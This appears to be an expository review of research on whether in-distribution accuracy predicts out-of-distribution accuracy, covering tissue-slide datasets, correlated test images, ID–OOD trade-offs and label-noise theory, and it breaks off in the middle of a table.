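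On tissue, models with 95% ID accuracy range from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the fifth hospital. Suppose they all had the same true accuracy of 75% there, and the whole range came from the choice of slides. If the range covers about four standard deviations, a typical model's average over ten slides is off by 11 points. The standard deviation of its accuracy on single slides would then be √10 times as large, or 36 points. The largest possible standard deviation around an average of 75% is 43 points, so each model would have to classify some slides almost perfectly and others almost entirely wrongly. Different models would also have to fail on different slides.

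A model that tends to answer "tumour" could show such variation, because slides differ greatly in how much tumour they contain. *PRISM* reports that splitting the Camelyon17 data by slide would leave parts with from 0.1% to 83% tumour patches. But Koh and colleagues balanced the two classes within each hospital, so a different set of slides, balanced in the same way, would give such a model about the same overall accuracy. Researchers should therefore estimate ρ separately for tumour and normal patches, so that they don't mistake a general bias towards one answer for a shortage of slides.

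### Copied aeroplanes and cats

Miller and colleagues used a simulation to test whether correlated test images could hide an accuracy trend. They used only the aeroplanes and cats from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, a pair of datasets with a very clear trend. From each test set, they picked k images per class and made randomly altered copies until they had 10,000 images again.

With k at 1 or 2, the fit was very poor. With k at 100 or 500, it was much better and the models varied far less. Miller and colleagues report that R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94. The models were trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so the scatter came only from the test images.

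They then did the same to the training set, filling it with 50,000 altered copies of a few images. This had little effect on the trend, and R² was 0.89 even when k was 2. A lack of variety in the training images can make every model worse, but in this simulation it did not make OOD accuracy much less predictable.

The simulation shows that correlated test images can cause a breakdown, but its worst cases are more extreme than the tissue data. When k is 2, the test set contains only four distinct images. Ten slides are equivalent to at least ten independent examples, and to about 200 if ρ is 0.05. The simulated test set has 200 distinct images when k is 100, and the fit was good there. This comparison is approximate because altered copies are not perfectly correlated, so 200 distinct images with their copies are equivalent to somewhat more than 200 independent examples. Models with a narrow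 range of ID accuracies would also need a larger test set to show the same R².

### Errors that models share across slides

Miller and colleagues took the idea of correlated examples from research on language models. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained each of their models ten times, with different seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy hardly varied between runs on standard test sets, but on a set of numerical reasoning problems the best and worst runs differed by about ten points.

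To find the cause, they split the variance of accuracy between runs into two parts. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. For N examples,

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different examples. The variance terms measure how unstable single answers are, and the covariance terms measure whether answers change together. For BERT, a widely used language model, the variance terms alone would give a standard deviation of 0.33 points on the numerical set. The actual value was 3.76 points, so nearly all of the instability came from groups of similar examples that a run got right or wrong together. Many of the unstable sets came from templates, which explains why their examples were so alike.

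The same method could show whether a shortage of slides causes the scatter on tissue. Consider models with equal ID accuracy, and let a be the average covariance between two patches on the same slide and b the average covariance between patches on different slides. With ten equally large slides and thousands of patches on each, the variance of OOD accuracy between models is approximately

b + (a − b)/10

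The second term shrinks as the hospital supplies more slides, but b does not. A large b would mean that some models fail across all the slides while others succeed, for example because they rely on colour to different degrees. The calculation needs only the models' stored predictions and the slide number of each patch, which the dataset includes.

An experiment by Koh and colleagues suggests that b is substantial. They moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides, containing about 6% of the hospital's patches, into the training set. Average accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. One slide could hardly help so much with the others unless the models were failing on something the slides have in common. However, the standard deviation between runs also rose, from 6.3 to 9.8 points.

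### Overlap between training and ID test images

Correlated images can also make ID accuracy misleading. This happened with iWildCam-WILDS, a collection of wildlife photographs from cameras that take short bursts of pictures when something moves. Version 1.0 split the images from the training cameras at random between the training set and the ID test set, so pictures of the same animal taken moments apart could end up in both.

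Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation between ID and OOD scores on this version than on version 2.0. When plotted, the models pretrained on ImageNet formed a nearly vertical line because their ID scores were similarly high while their OOD scores varied widely. Version 2.0 splits the images by date, so no burst appears in both sets, and the pretrained models have an R² of 0.88 on that version.

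Both versions test OOD performance on cameras absent from the training data, so they differ mainly in how they measure ID performance. The two experiments also differed in image resolution, some training settings and the treatment of label noise, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split is the primary cause. Version 2.0 still has some near-duplicates, especially empty frames that the same camera took at similar times of day.

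Overlap between training and test images hides differences between models. Suppose 80% of the ID test images have a near-twin in the training set and every model gets those right. A model with 60% accuracy on the remaining 20% then scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 92%, and one with 80% accuracy scores 96%. The 20-point difference shrinks to four points, so the models look nearly equal on ID data even though they may perform very differently on images from a new camera.

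The tissue data have a similar fault, because the ID test patches come from the training slides. About nine in ten patches from those slides are in the training set, so most ID test patches probably overlap with a training patch. Koh and colleagues offer this set only for validation, since in practice nobody would have labels for only a random sample of a slide's patches.

When they chose settings by ID accuracy, their ten runs averaged 98.7% on the ID patches, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 65.8% at the fifth hospital, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. On a plot, the runs would form a nearly vertical line, as the pretrained wildlife models do.

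Siddique and colleagues avoided the overlap by testing on three patients from the training hospitals whose slides they had kept out of training. Their ResNets scored 91.0%, but 76% of these patches were normal. The networks recognised 98.9% of the normal patches and 65.9% of the tumour patches, so they would score 82.4% on a balanced set. At the fifth hospital they scored 67.6%, which is 14.8 points lower. The DenseNet in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, which had the usual overlap, fell 29.3 points, from 96.6% to 67.3%. About half of the usual drop may therefore come from new patients rather than from a new hospital, although three patients and two different networks are weak evidence for the exact share.

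It is unclear whether a test on new patients would also restore the accuracy trend. Such a test should spread out the models' ID accuracies, but with so few patients those accuracies would be imprecise. *PRISM* also splits its patches at random within each hospital, to avoid very unequal shares of tumour, and describes its ID scores as optimistic because of this random split.

### The same ten slides with a clearer trend

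Changes in training strengthen the trend on the same test set, which is the best evidence that a shortage of slides doesn't fully explain the scatter. Early stopping on ID data and colour jitter both raised R², which reached 0.95 with jitter and averaging over seeds. Ten slides are therefore enough to show a trend in models trained in these ways.

The number of slides also can't explain why accuracy varies more at one of the two hospitals outside the training set than at the other, since each has ten slides. In the ERM experiments of Koh and colleagues, accuracy varied between seeds by 3.1 points at the fourth hospital and 6.4 at the fifth. With CORAL, it varied by 1.4 and 7.7 points. Part of this difference comes from stopping each run when accuracy at the fourth hospital was highest, which makes the results there more alike.

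Nor does scatter require correlated test images. Gaussian noise hides the trend on CIFAR-10-C, where the 10,000 test images are all different photographs.

A shortage of slides could still amplify differences that arise in training. If some models rely heavily on colour, and the ten slides vary in how strongly the laboratory stained them, those models will fail more on some slides than on others. Colour jitter would then reduce both the real differences between models and the extra scatter from having few slides. The higher R² with jitter therefore rules out the test set as the only cause, but it doesn't measure how much the test set contributes.

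### What would more slides and hospitals show?

Testing the models on more slides from the fifth hospital would show how much of the scatter comes from having too few. If the scatter came mainly from the choice of slides, increasing their number from ten to 100 would cut its variance to about a tenth. If the scatter stayed the same, it would reflect real differences in how well the models handle that hospital. The original Camelyon17 collection has 1,000 slides from the five hospitals, but pathologists have marked the tumour regions on only 50 of them, so labelling is the main obstacle.

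More slides from one hospital can't show whether the same models would do well at others. Testing that requires many hospitals, with a separate plot for each. A model that lay above the line at most hospitals would have a general advantage. If its position changed from one hospital to the next, a developer couldn't use results from one new hospital to choose a model for another.

No evaluation appears to have done this for tumour detection with a large collection of models. *PRISM* comes close, since it trains on each of the five Camelyon17 hospitals in turn and tests on each of the others, giving 20 train-test pairs. But it includes only eight foundation models, and all its patches come from the same 50 slides.

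*Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) contains the closest published plot, which shows each model as a point, with accuracy within institutions on one axis and across institutions on the other. Each model decides which of two patches is more like a reference patch. In the harder version, the correct patch comes from a different institution than the reference, so a model that judges by staining tends to choose wrongly. One of the two data sources is TCGA, a large cancer archive with slides from many institutions. On TCGA, the pathology foundation models scored between 63% and 69% within institutions but between 18% and 44% across them.

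The range widened from six points on familiar institutions to 26 points on unfamiliar ones, in an archive much more varied than ten slides from one hospital. This suggests that wide scatter can occur without a shortage of institutions. But the task was designed to put tissue type and staining in conflict, and a tumour classifier may not face that conflict, so we can't tell from it how much of the scatter on Camelyon17-WILDS would remain with more slides.

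## Can higher in-distribution accuracy go with lower out-of-distribution accuracy?

ID accuracy is a poor guide to OOD accuracy on noisy images and on tissue from a new hospital. It would be worse if models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, because choosing models by ID accuracy would then tend to select those that do worse OOD. Such a reversal is easy to construct in theory, but researchers disagree about how much it matters in real data.

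### One sound feature and one spurious feature

Suppose each example has two features, and each feature suggests an answer. The sound feature is right 80% of the time in both sources. The spurious feature is right 90% of the time in the training source but only 30% of the time in the new one. If a model follows the spurious feature on a random share p of its predictions and the sound feature on the rest, its accuracies in percent are

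ID accuracy = 80 + 10p

OOD accuracy = 80 − 50p

A model that never follows the spurious feature scores 80% on both sources. One that follows it half the time scores 85% ID and 55% OOD, and one that always follows it scores 90% ID and 30% OOD. The three models lie exactly on a line with negative slope, so R² is 1, and OOD accuracy falls five points for each point of ID accuracy gained.

Training by ERM favours the third model. If the two features err independently, the spurious feature is right and the sound one wrong on 18% of ID examples, while the opposite happens on 8%. The most accurate rule for the training source therefore follows the spurious feature whenever the two disagree. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, call this misspecification, meaning that maximising ID accuracy works against OOD accuracy.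 It closely resembles the structural conflict that D'Amour and colleagues illustrated with ink marks around moles. More data from the same source would not remove the conflict, because the spurious feature would still be right 90% of the time.

The slope of the trend depends on how useful the spurious feature is in the training source. In the table, that usefulness varies while the feature's OOD accuracy stays at 30%. Each cell lists ID accuracy first, then OOD accuracy.

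| Spurious feature's ID accuracy | Never followed | Followed half the time | Always followed | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% / 80% | 75% / 55% | 70% / 30% | rising |
| 80% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 55% | 80% / 30% | vertical |
| 90% | 80% / 80% | 85% / 55% | 90% / 30% | falling |

The middle row is a case of underspecification, because ID accuracy gives no reason to prefer one model to another.

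Differences in how well models have learned the sound feature work against a falling trend. Suppose models follow the spurious feature half the time on average, as in the bottom row, and their accuracy when they use the sound feature averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If these two quantities vary independently and by fairly small amounts, the overall trend falls only when p varies by more than about 11 points; with less variation, it rises. The same task and shift can therefore produce a rising trend, a falling one or none, depending on which models researchers collect.

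### A broad search that found no falling line

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) looked for patterns across many shifts. They fine-tuned (trained further on data for a new task) more than 31,000 networks, using nine image architectures pretrained on ImageNet. They tested each network on held-out images from the same dataset (ID) and on other datasets with the same classes (OOD). Their 36 datasets, grouped into ten tasks, gave 172 ID/OOD pairs.

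They describe four typical patterns:

| Pattern on the plot | Example of a shift | Relation between the accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | clip art to sketches | higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy |
| Vertical line | sketches to photographs | nearly equal ID accuracy, very different OOD accuracy |
| Horizontal line near zero | infographics to quick drawings | every model fails on the new source |
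| No clear trend | one wildlife camera site to another | both accuracies vary, with almost no relation |

The pattern depended mostly on the task. Almost every pair from Office-Home (pictures of everyday objects in four styles) and from the satellite images had a rising line. Pairs from SVIRO, a set of computer-generated car interiors, and from the tissue images in Camelyon17-WILDS nearly always had a vertical line.

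Wenzel and colleagues found no case where OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose. They "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness", and they conclude that maximising ID accuracy is still a good way to maximise OOD accuracy. They accept that trade-offs may exist, but suggest that these are uncommon unless someone has chosen the test set adversarially.

Their averages partly support this advice. Of all the measures they could compute on ID data, classification error was the best predictor of OOD error, with an average rank correlation of 0.49. Error on artificially corrupted images came close, at 0.44, but its correlation fell to 0.01 after they adjusted for ID error. Even with a rank correlation of 0.49, ranking models by ID error puts many pairs in the wrong order. The average also includes both tasks where ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy almost perfectly and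 tasks where it hardly predicts it at all.

The plots also could not show a falling trend among the models they omit. Wenzel and colleagues tried many learning rates and training lengths on part of the data, then kept four combinations that included the best performers for each architecture. They also left networks trained on only a few examples, and networks in which they trained only the last layer, out of the plots.

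### Ten tissue networks with new last layers

Teney and colleagues looked for a falling trend in the tissue data, where Wenzel and colleagues had found a vertical line. They started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different seeds. In each network, they retrained only the last layer, a linear classifier, from a random start. They did this for each combination of ten new seeds and ten training lengths, from one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 standard models.

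Teney and colleagues plotted each network separately. Within a plot, the retraining seed made little difference, but among models trained for different numbers of epochs, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. This pattern appeared in nearly all ten networks. The effect is small, however. The enlarged plots, which use the fourth hospital as the OOD source, span only about two percentage points of accuracy on each axis.

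To cover a wider range, they also trained last layers in groups of 24, with an added penalty for relying on the same features. The training loss for a group is

L = L(classification) + λ · L(diversity)

L(diversity) = Σₓ Σᵢ﹤ⱼ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)

Here h is the list of features that the fixed layers compute from a training patch x, and gᵢ(h) is classifier i's highest class score. The gradient ∇gᵢ(h) shows how much that score would change with each feature. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights for the highest-scoring class. The dot product of two such lists is large when both classifiers put weight on the same features in the same direction, and zero when they use entirely different features. The 24 classifiers form 276 pairs to compare for each patch.

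In the example with two features, every classifier would use the spurious feature if trained with the classification loss alone. The diversity term penalizes this repetition, so some classifiers use the sound feature instead, even though this gives them a higher classification loss. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Teney and colleagues chose λ = 10 and groups of 24 classifiers because these settings gave a wide range of ID accuracies.

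They ran this method as many times as the standard one, which produced 24,000 more models. Their plots now ran from 70% to 100% ID accuracy, and the falling trend became much easier to see. In some networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the model that did best on the new hospital did not have the highest ID accuracy. In other networks, the pattern was unclear, and even the diverse classifiers left large parts of the plot empty.

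### How a pooled plot hides the falling trend

Wenzel and colleagues saw a vertical line in the same dataset. Teney and colleagues attribute the line to biased sampling of models. To demonstrate this, they took their own standard models and plotted only the ten networks trained for ten epochs. The points formed a vertical line, with no sign of the falling trend.

In this plot, fixing the number of epochs removes the differences that produced the trend within each network, and pooling adds much larger differences between networks. For example, suppose that within each network, ID accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and OOD accuracy falls by one point for each point of ID accuracy gained. Suppose also that the networks' average ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, that their average OOD accuracies have one of 6.4 points, as in the repeated runs of Koh and colleagues,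 and that the two averages are unrelated. The correlation is then −1 within every network but about −0.06 in the pooled plot.

The pooled plot is still the right one for some decisions, such as choosing one of ten finished networks. The large differences between networks matter most there, and ID accuracy doesn't predict them. The falling trend matters when a developer has already picked a network and must decide how long to train its last layer. For standard training on tissue, that decision affects OOD accuracy by only about two points.

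Teney and colleagues add that testing many architectures doesn't guarantee varied behaviour. They cite evidence that convolutional networks and vision transformers fail in similar ways, and that different architectures are biased toward simple features. A collection of thousands of networks can therefore still cover little of the plot.

### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues tested five other datasets without the diversity penalty, because a trade-off found with it could be attributed to deliberately training unusual models. They trained standard architectures with ERM and common alternatives, such as balancing the classes during training. They repeated each experiment with ten seeds and plotted the model after every epoch.

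They report inverse patterns on four of the five datasets, but the strength varies a great deal:

| Dataset | Task | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | sort abstracts of preprints from a later period | clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | tell two kinds of bird apart when backgrounds change | clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | detect toxic comments that mention different groups | trade-off with fine-tuning, minimal when only the last layer is trained |
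| WildTime-Yearbook | classify portraits from a later period as male or female | mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | predict from hospital records whether a patient will soon return | mostly rising |

On WildTime-arXiv, a small language model assigns each abstract to one of 172 subject categories. ID accuracy ranges from roughly 44% to 54%, and OOD accuracy from roughly 39% to 49%. OOD accuracy tends to fall as ID accuracy rises, both across epochs and seeds of one training method and across methods.

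A plausible cause is that some subjects become more popular over time. Suppose that 20% of abstracts are ambiguous between two categories, and that the first category is correct for 75% of them in the training period but only 25% later. A model that always picks the first category gets 75% of these abstracts right at first and 25% later. A model that picks each category half the time, at random, gets 50% right in both periods. Overall, the first model is five points more accurate on data from the training period and five points less accurate on later data. The misleading feature it relies on is how common each category used to be.

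Waterbirds is an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In training, each kind of bird usually appears on its own type of background, while in the test data each kind appears equally often on both types. Teney and colleagues tested linear classifiers on the fixed features of a ResNet-50 and fully fine-tuned ResNet-50s, and in both cases OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose. With the linear classifiers, ID accuracy ranged from roughly 87% to 97% and OOD accuracy from roughly 52% to 88%.

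The Waterbirds plots change the score as well as the source, though. The vertical axis shows worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handles worst. This score can fall as average accuracy rises, even on the same images. If 95% of the images have the usual background, a model that improves from 90% to 98% on them but drops from 80% to 50% on the rest raises its average from 89.5% to 95.6%. Waterbirds is therefore good evidence that models can gain accuracy from a misleading background, but weaker evidence that average accuracy on one source falls as average accuracy on another rises. CivilComments has the same limitation.

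The plots also highlight two epochs from each run, the one with the best ID accuracy and the one with the best OOD accuracy. The second can't have higher ID accuracy or lower OOD accuracy than the first, so the pair suggests a trade-off whenever the two epochs differ, even if the accuracies only fluctuate at random. If ID and OOD accuracy fluctuated independently by one point over 20 epochs, the two epochs would differ by about 1.9 points in both accuracies. The trade-off on WildTime-arXiv is more convincing because it also appears between training methods, across a range of about ten points.

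Other published results suggest that the two clear cases aren't isolated. Teney and colleagues point to three tests of whether one sentence follows from another in which higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. The training data for this task contain many misleading shortcuts. They also cite plots by Ramé and colleagues in which OOD accuracy rises and then falls as ID accuracy increases. Naganuma and colleagues later tried a wider range of training settings than earlier studies and found that the relation between ID and OOD accuracy varied more than a single line can describe. However, Teney and colleagues searched for inverse patterns, so their list can't show how common these patterns are.

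### Does a larger shift reverse the trend?

Teney and colleagues propose that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. A mild shift, such as ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, produces a rising line. A larger shift makes more features unreliable and produces a vertical line or a cloud. A still larger shift produces a falling line, and an extreme shift leaves every model with low OOD accuracy. They place the tissue data in the falling-line group and describe the ordering as rather informal.

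Their theory gives this idea some support. They prove that, in linear regression, adding a spurious feature lowers the error on the training source, and raises it on the new source if the feature's reliability changes enough. For example, the target could be y = z + e, where z is a sound feature and e is random noise with variance 1. The spurious feature equals y plus separate noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the training source. On that source, the best model that uses both features has an average squared error of 0.2, compared with 1 for a model that uses only z.

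If the second feature's noise has a standard deviation of 2 in the new source, the first model's error rises to 2.6, while the second model's stays at 1. The extra feature helps on both sources when the standard deviation in the new source is below 1.22, but hurts on the new source when it is higher. The feature still points in the right direction after the shift, so a spurious feature can do harm just by becoming less reliable.

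Wenzel and colleagues' results fit the ordering less well. They measured each task's difficulty by the share of ID accuracy that models lose on the new data, and found no clear relation between difficulty and how well ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. The averages for the DeiT transformer, one of the architectures they tested, illustrate this.

| Task | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Share of ID accuracy lost | Pattern across models |
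|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 53.2% | 45.7% | 14% | rising |
| Tissue (Camelyon17) | 97.8% | 84.4% | 14% | vertical |
| Car interiors (SVIRO) | 98.6% | 78.1% | 21% | vertical |
| Everyday objects (Office-Home) | 86.9% | 65.9% | 24% | rising |
| Drawings and photographs (DomainNet) | 68.4% | 29.7% | 57% | almost always rising |

Models lose the same share of their accuracy on satellite images and tissue, but the patterns differ. They lose four times that share on DomainNet, where nearly every pair has a rising line. Accuracy loss is only one measure of a shift's size, but Teney and colleagues don't offer another that would put these tasks in the proposed order.

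In this table, the vertical lines occur where ID accuracy is close to 100%, which leaves it little room to vary between models, whatever the shift. Wenzel and colleagues considered this explanation but rejected it as a full account. They argue that if the ID data were simply too easy to separate good networks from bad ones, the same networks should do best on every new dataset, but the order seemed largely random. Their argument assumes that one general quality makes a network good on all new data. If different features help under different shifts, the ID data could still be too easy to reveal the differences that matter for each shift.

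The tissue data raise a more basic problem for the ordering, because the pattern depends on the collection of models as well as on the shift. For the same shift, Wenzel and colleagues found a vertical line and Teney and colleagues found a falling one.

### How strong is the case for a trade-off?

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues claim only that higher in-distribution performance sometimes goes with lower out-of-distribution performance in real data. In a supplement, they respond to reviewers who found this unsurprising and say that showing it happens doesn't require a survey of many datasets. WildTime-arXiv is a sufficient example, with a trade-off of several points under ordinary training methods and the same metric used for both in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance.

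The tissue result is less certain. The standard models cover a very narrow range of in-distribution accuracy, and the downward trend among them is similarly small. The trend appears in nearly all ten networks, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to be the cause. But the networks share training data and test slides, so their results are not independent.

The overlap between training and ID test patches may also contribute to the falling trend. A last layer that fits peculiarities of the training slides would gain ID accuracy without learning anything useful about other patients. The trend might therefore reflect memorised slides as well as a feature, such as colour, that predicts tumour in the training hospitals but misleads elsewhere. Researchers could separate the two by measuring ID accuracy on new patients from the training hospitals. If the trend then became flat or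 rose, memorisation would be the better explanation.

Freezing the features is another limitation. Retraining the last layer can only reweight features the network already computes, whereas full training can also change the features. Teney and colleagues did not apply the diversity method to whole networks because it would have taken too much computation. Their results on CivilComments show that the difference can matter, since the trade-off was minimal with frozen features and larger with fine-tuning.

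The diverse models extend the range of ID accuracy, but many are ones no developer would use. A last layer with 75% ID accuracy on a task where ordinary ones reach 97% may perform poorly at both hospitals. The relevant part of the plot is just below the highest ID accuracy, where a developer might accept losing one or two points of ID accuracy for a large gain in OOD accuracy.

Some methods also improve both accuracies. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the best published methods on the tissue data exceed the highest ID and OOD accuracies in their own experiments. These methods add knowledge about the task that the training labels don't supply, much as colour jitter does in the experiments of Miller and colleagues. The trade-off therefore applies when the architecture, training set and objective are fixed. A developer who faces it can either accept lower ID accuracy or look for information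 that makes the model rely less on the misleading feature.

The tissue result is also compatible with underspecification, which can explain the large differences between networks. Within one network, the last small gain in ID accuracy may still come partly from features that reduce accuracy at a new hospital, but for standard models this effect is much smaller than the differences between networks.

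### Should developers choose models by ID accuracy?

Miller and colleagues saw a practical benefit in the accuracy trend, since a developer who can rely on it needs to track only one number. Wenzel and colleagues found the trend on only some datasets, but they still recommend that practitioners who want better OOD accuracy focus mainly on reducing ID error. They think there is minimal risk of overfitting a large pretrained model to the new task, and they advise against limiting a model's capacity to make it more robust.

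Teney and colleagues disagree because OOD accuracy can rise with ID accuracy up to a point and then fall. In that case, a developer who chooses the model with the highest ID accuracy will miss the one with the highest OOD accuracy. They recommend tracking several measures, such as accuracy on data from several sources, or checking a model's reasons for its predictions on representative examples.

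The two sides disagree less than these recommendations suggest. Wenzel and colleagues also found that accuracy on other OOD datasets predicted accuracy on the OOD dataset of interest better than ID accuracy did, and they call this the most reliable way to select a model. Their advice to maximise ID accuracy matters most to a developer who has no other OOD datasets. It is a reasonable default in that case, because OOD accuracy often rises with ID accuracy and a model with very poor ID accuracy is rarely accurate on other data. But it is a weak reason to choose a model with 98.5% ID accuracy over one with 98.0%, especially on a task like tissue classification.

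Selecting models by ID accuracy can also hide the effect that researchers want to study when they compare training methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which compares methods meant to work on new sources, argues that each method should specify how to select a model. If every method selects by ID accuracy, a method that raises OOD accuracy but lowers ID accuracy somewhat will seem useless, because the selection step discards the models with the highest OOD accuracy.

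Teney and colleagues give two examples of studies that could not have revealed a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy, though the studies' conclusions may still be right. Angarano and colleagues compared image architectures with methods for generalising to new sources, and concluded that modern architectures do better. But they kept only the models with the best accuracy on the training sources, and trained each for a fixed, large number of epochs. Lynch and colleagues built a benchmark of misleading backgrounds and reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, with every method at 98–99% ID accuracy. They had tuned the methods for ID accuracy, so their plot could show little more than a vertical line.

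A few dozen labelled examples can be enough to detect a harmful reversal. In the example with two features, the models that score 80% and 85% on familiar data score 80% and 55% on the new source. With 50 independent labelled examples from that source, and if the two models' errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so a gap of 25 points would usually be visible. A gap of two points near 82% accuracy, similar to the one among the standard tissue models, would need about 3,000 independent examples to reach two standard errors. Ten slides may provide only a few hundred, so a developer could miss a reversal that small, but choosing the worse model would then lower accuracy by only about two points.

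## Do label errors and irrelevant features reverse the trend?

A spurious feature can reverse the accuracy trend even when every training label is right. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different cause that starts with label noise, or wrong labels in the training data. Large networks often reach 100% accuracy on their training data, so they fit the wrong labels too. To do so, they may use nuisance features, which carry no information about the label. Such a model can stay accurate on in-distribution data but fail when the nuisance features shift.

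### Fitting one wrong label

Suppose a linear classifier sorts examples into two classes, +1 and −1, by the sign of a score. One feature always equals the true label and has a weight of 1. The other 400 are nuisance features, each +1 or −1 at random. If all the training labels are correct, the classifier can give the nuisance features zero weight, and every example scores +1 or −1.

Suppose one training example is really +1 but is labeled −1. The sound feature gives it a score of 1, so the nuisance features must contribute −2 to bring the score to −1. The smallest weights that do this have size 0.005, since 400 × 0.005 = 2, and each weight has the opposite sign to the example's value for that feature. On any other example, the 400 contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.005 × √400 = 0.1, which is too small to change the sign of a score of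 1, so ID accuracy stays at practically 100%.

If the nuisance features then shift by an average of 0.75, always in the direction that lowers the score, their contributions add up instead of cancelling. Scores fall by 400 × 0.005 × 0.75 = 1.5. Examples of the positive class drop from about 1 to about −0.5, so the classifier predicts −1 almost every time and OOD accuracy is about 50%.

This failure requires both the wrong label and the nuisance features. With correct labels, the classifier can fit the data without putting weight on the nuisance features, so shifting them changes nothing. Without nuisance features, it couldn't fit the wrong label, because the example would look exactly like correctly labelled ones. With only 16 nuisance features, it could fit the label, but their weights would have to be 0.125 and it would misclassify about 2% of new examples. With many nuisance features, it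 can fit one wrong label with little loss of ID accuracy, but fitting 50 wrong labels with the 400 features would lower ID accuracy to roughly 90%.

### The lower bound on OOD error

Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each example x has d signal features and k nuisance features, and some linear classifier that uses only the signal features labels every example correctly. A shift adds a random vector δ to x. It changes only the nuisance features, independently of one another, with mean νᵢ in feature i and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The trained classifier has weights w and score wᵀx, and m is the number of nuisance features to which it gives a nonzero weight. The theorem has three conditions:

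- Each of these m weights has a size between τ and M.
- The average shift works against the weights, so that −Σ wᵢνᵢ ≥ γ Σ|wᵢ| for some γ above zero.
- No positive score on familiar data exceeds C, and C is at most mτγ.

Then, for any example with a positive score, the probability that the shift makes the score zero or negative is at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = (mτγ − C)² / (2mσ²M²)

The shift lowers scores by at least mτγ on average, and C is the most that any positive example's score can fall before its prediction changes.

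In the example above, m is 400, τ and M are both 0.005 and γ is 0.75, so mτγ is 1.5. About 98% of positive examples score 1.2 or less. For them, with C at 1.2 and σ at 1, Γ is 0.09/0.02, or 4.5, and the bound is 98.9%. The bound falls to 39% if γ is 0.65 and to nothing if γ is 0.6. (The theorem covers all positive examples at once, but a corollary allows for some with higher scores.)

Negative examples only move further from the boundary, so when the classes are the same size, a shift like this can't raise overall error much above 50%. The corollary also covers shifts that move some examples in one direction and some in the other, which reduce accuracy on both classes.

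The theorem concerns one classifier at a time, so it doesn't prove that OOD accuracy will fall as ID accuracy rises across a collection of models. For that to happen, something must also raise ID accuracy while adding weight to nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues see a link in their corollary, where a larger share of low-scoring examples raises the bound on OOD error and, they say, lowers a bound on ID error. But they count those examples by predicted class, whether or not the prediction is correct, so the share doesn't limit ID error.

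The argument that wrong labels produce such weights has a smaller gap. Sanyal and colleagues' proof covers the classifier that fits every training label exactly with the smallest weights. It gives a lower bound on that classifier's largest nuisance weight, but the theorem needs a lower bound on the smallest nuisance weight in use. They rely on a simulation to show that both the number and the average size of the nuisance weights grow with label noise.

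### A shift aimed at each classifier

The simulation has one signal feature and 299 nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues flipped up to 20% of the training labels and trained logistic regression with a light ℓ1 penalty on sets of a few hundred examples. They measured ID accuracy on new, correctly labelled data. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when the training labels were correct, but OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose when 20% of the labels were wrong.

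Sanyal and colleagues gave each classifier in this simulation its own shift. After training a classifier, they moved each nuisance feature by an average of 0.25 in the direction opposite to the sign of the classifier's weight on that feature. This resembles the adversarial shifts that Miller and colleagues used to break their own simulated trend, more than it does a new hospital or a noise program, which is the same for every model.

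Sanyal and colleagues also varied the angle between the average shift and the direction that hurts the classifier most. With correct labels, the trend rose at every angle. With wrong labels, it fell when the angle was below 45° and became more positive as the angle approached 90°. In 300 dimensions, a random direction is typically within a few degrees of 90° from the most harmful one. Sanyal and colleagues argue that an exact right angle is unlikely and that "even slight misalignment will suffice", but in their own simulation a slight departure from 90° did not reverse the trend. They therefore still need to explain why a natural shift would point so strongly against the weights.

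### Digits and satellite images

The image experiments provide such a reason by adding a spurious feature. In the first, Sanyal and colleagues had networks classify whether a handwritten digit is below 5. They linked colour to the label for 35% of the digits in one part of the training data, 70% in another, and only 10% in the shifted test set. They flipped some of the training labels and trained small networks of different widths until each network fitted every label.

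For the second, they used five classes of satellite images from the FMoW collection. In 90% of the training images, the class matched the region of the world, so military facilities, for example, were usually in Asia. They gave half the training images wrong labels and tested on the later years in the original WILDS test set. They fine-tuned about 400 networks, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and weight decay.

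Sanyal and colleagues plot each trend but give no correlation coefficients. The ranges below are approximate because they come from the plots' axes.

| Data | Wrong training labels | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | none | 92–96% | 80–88% | rising |
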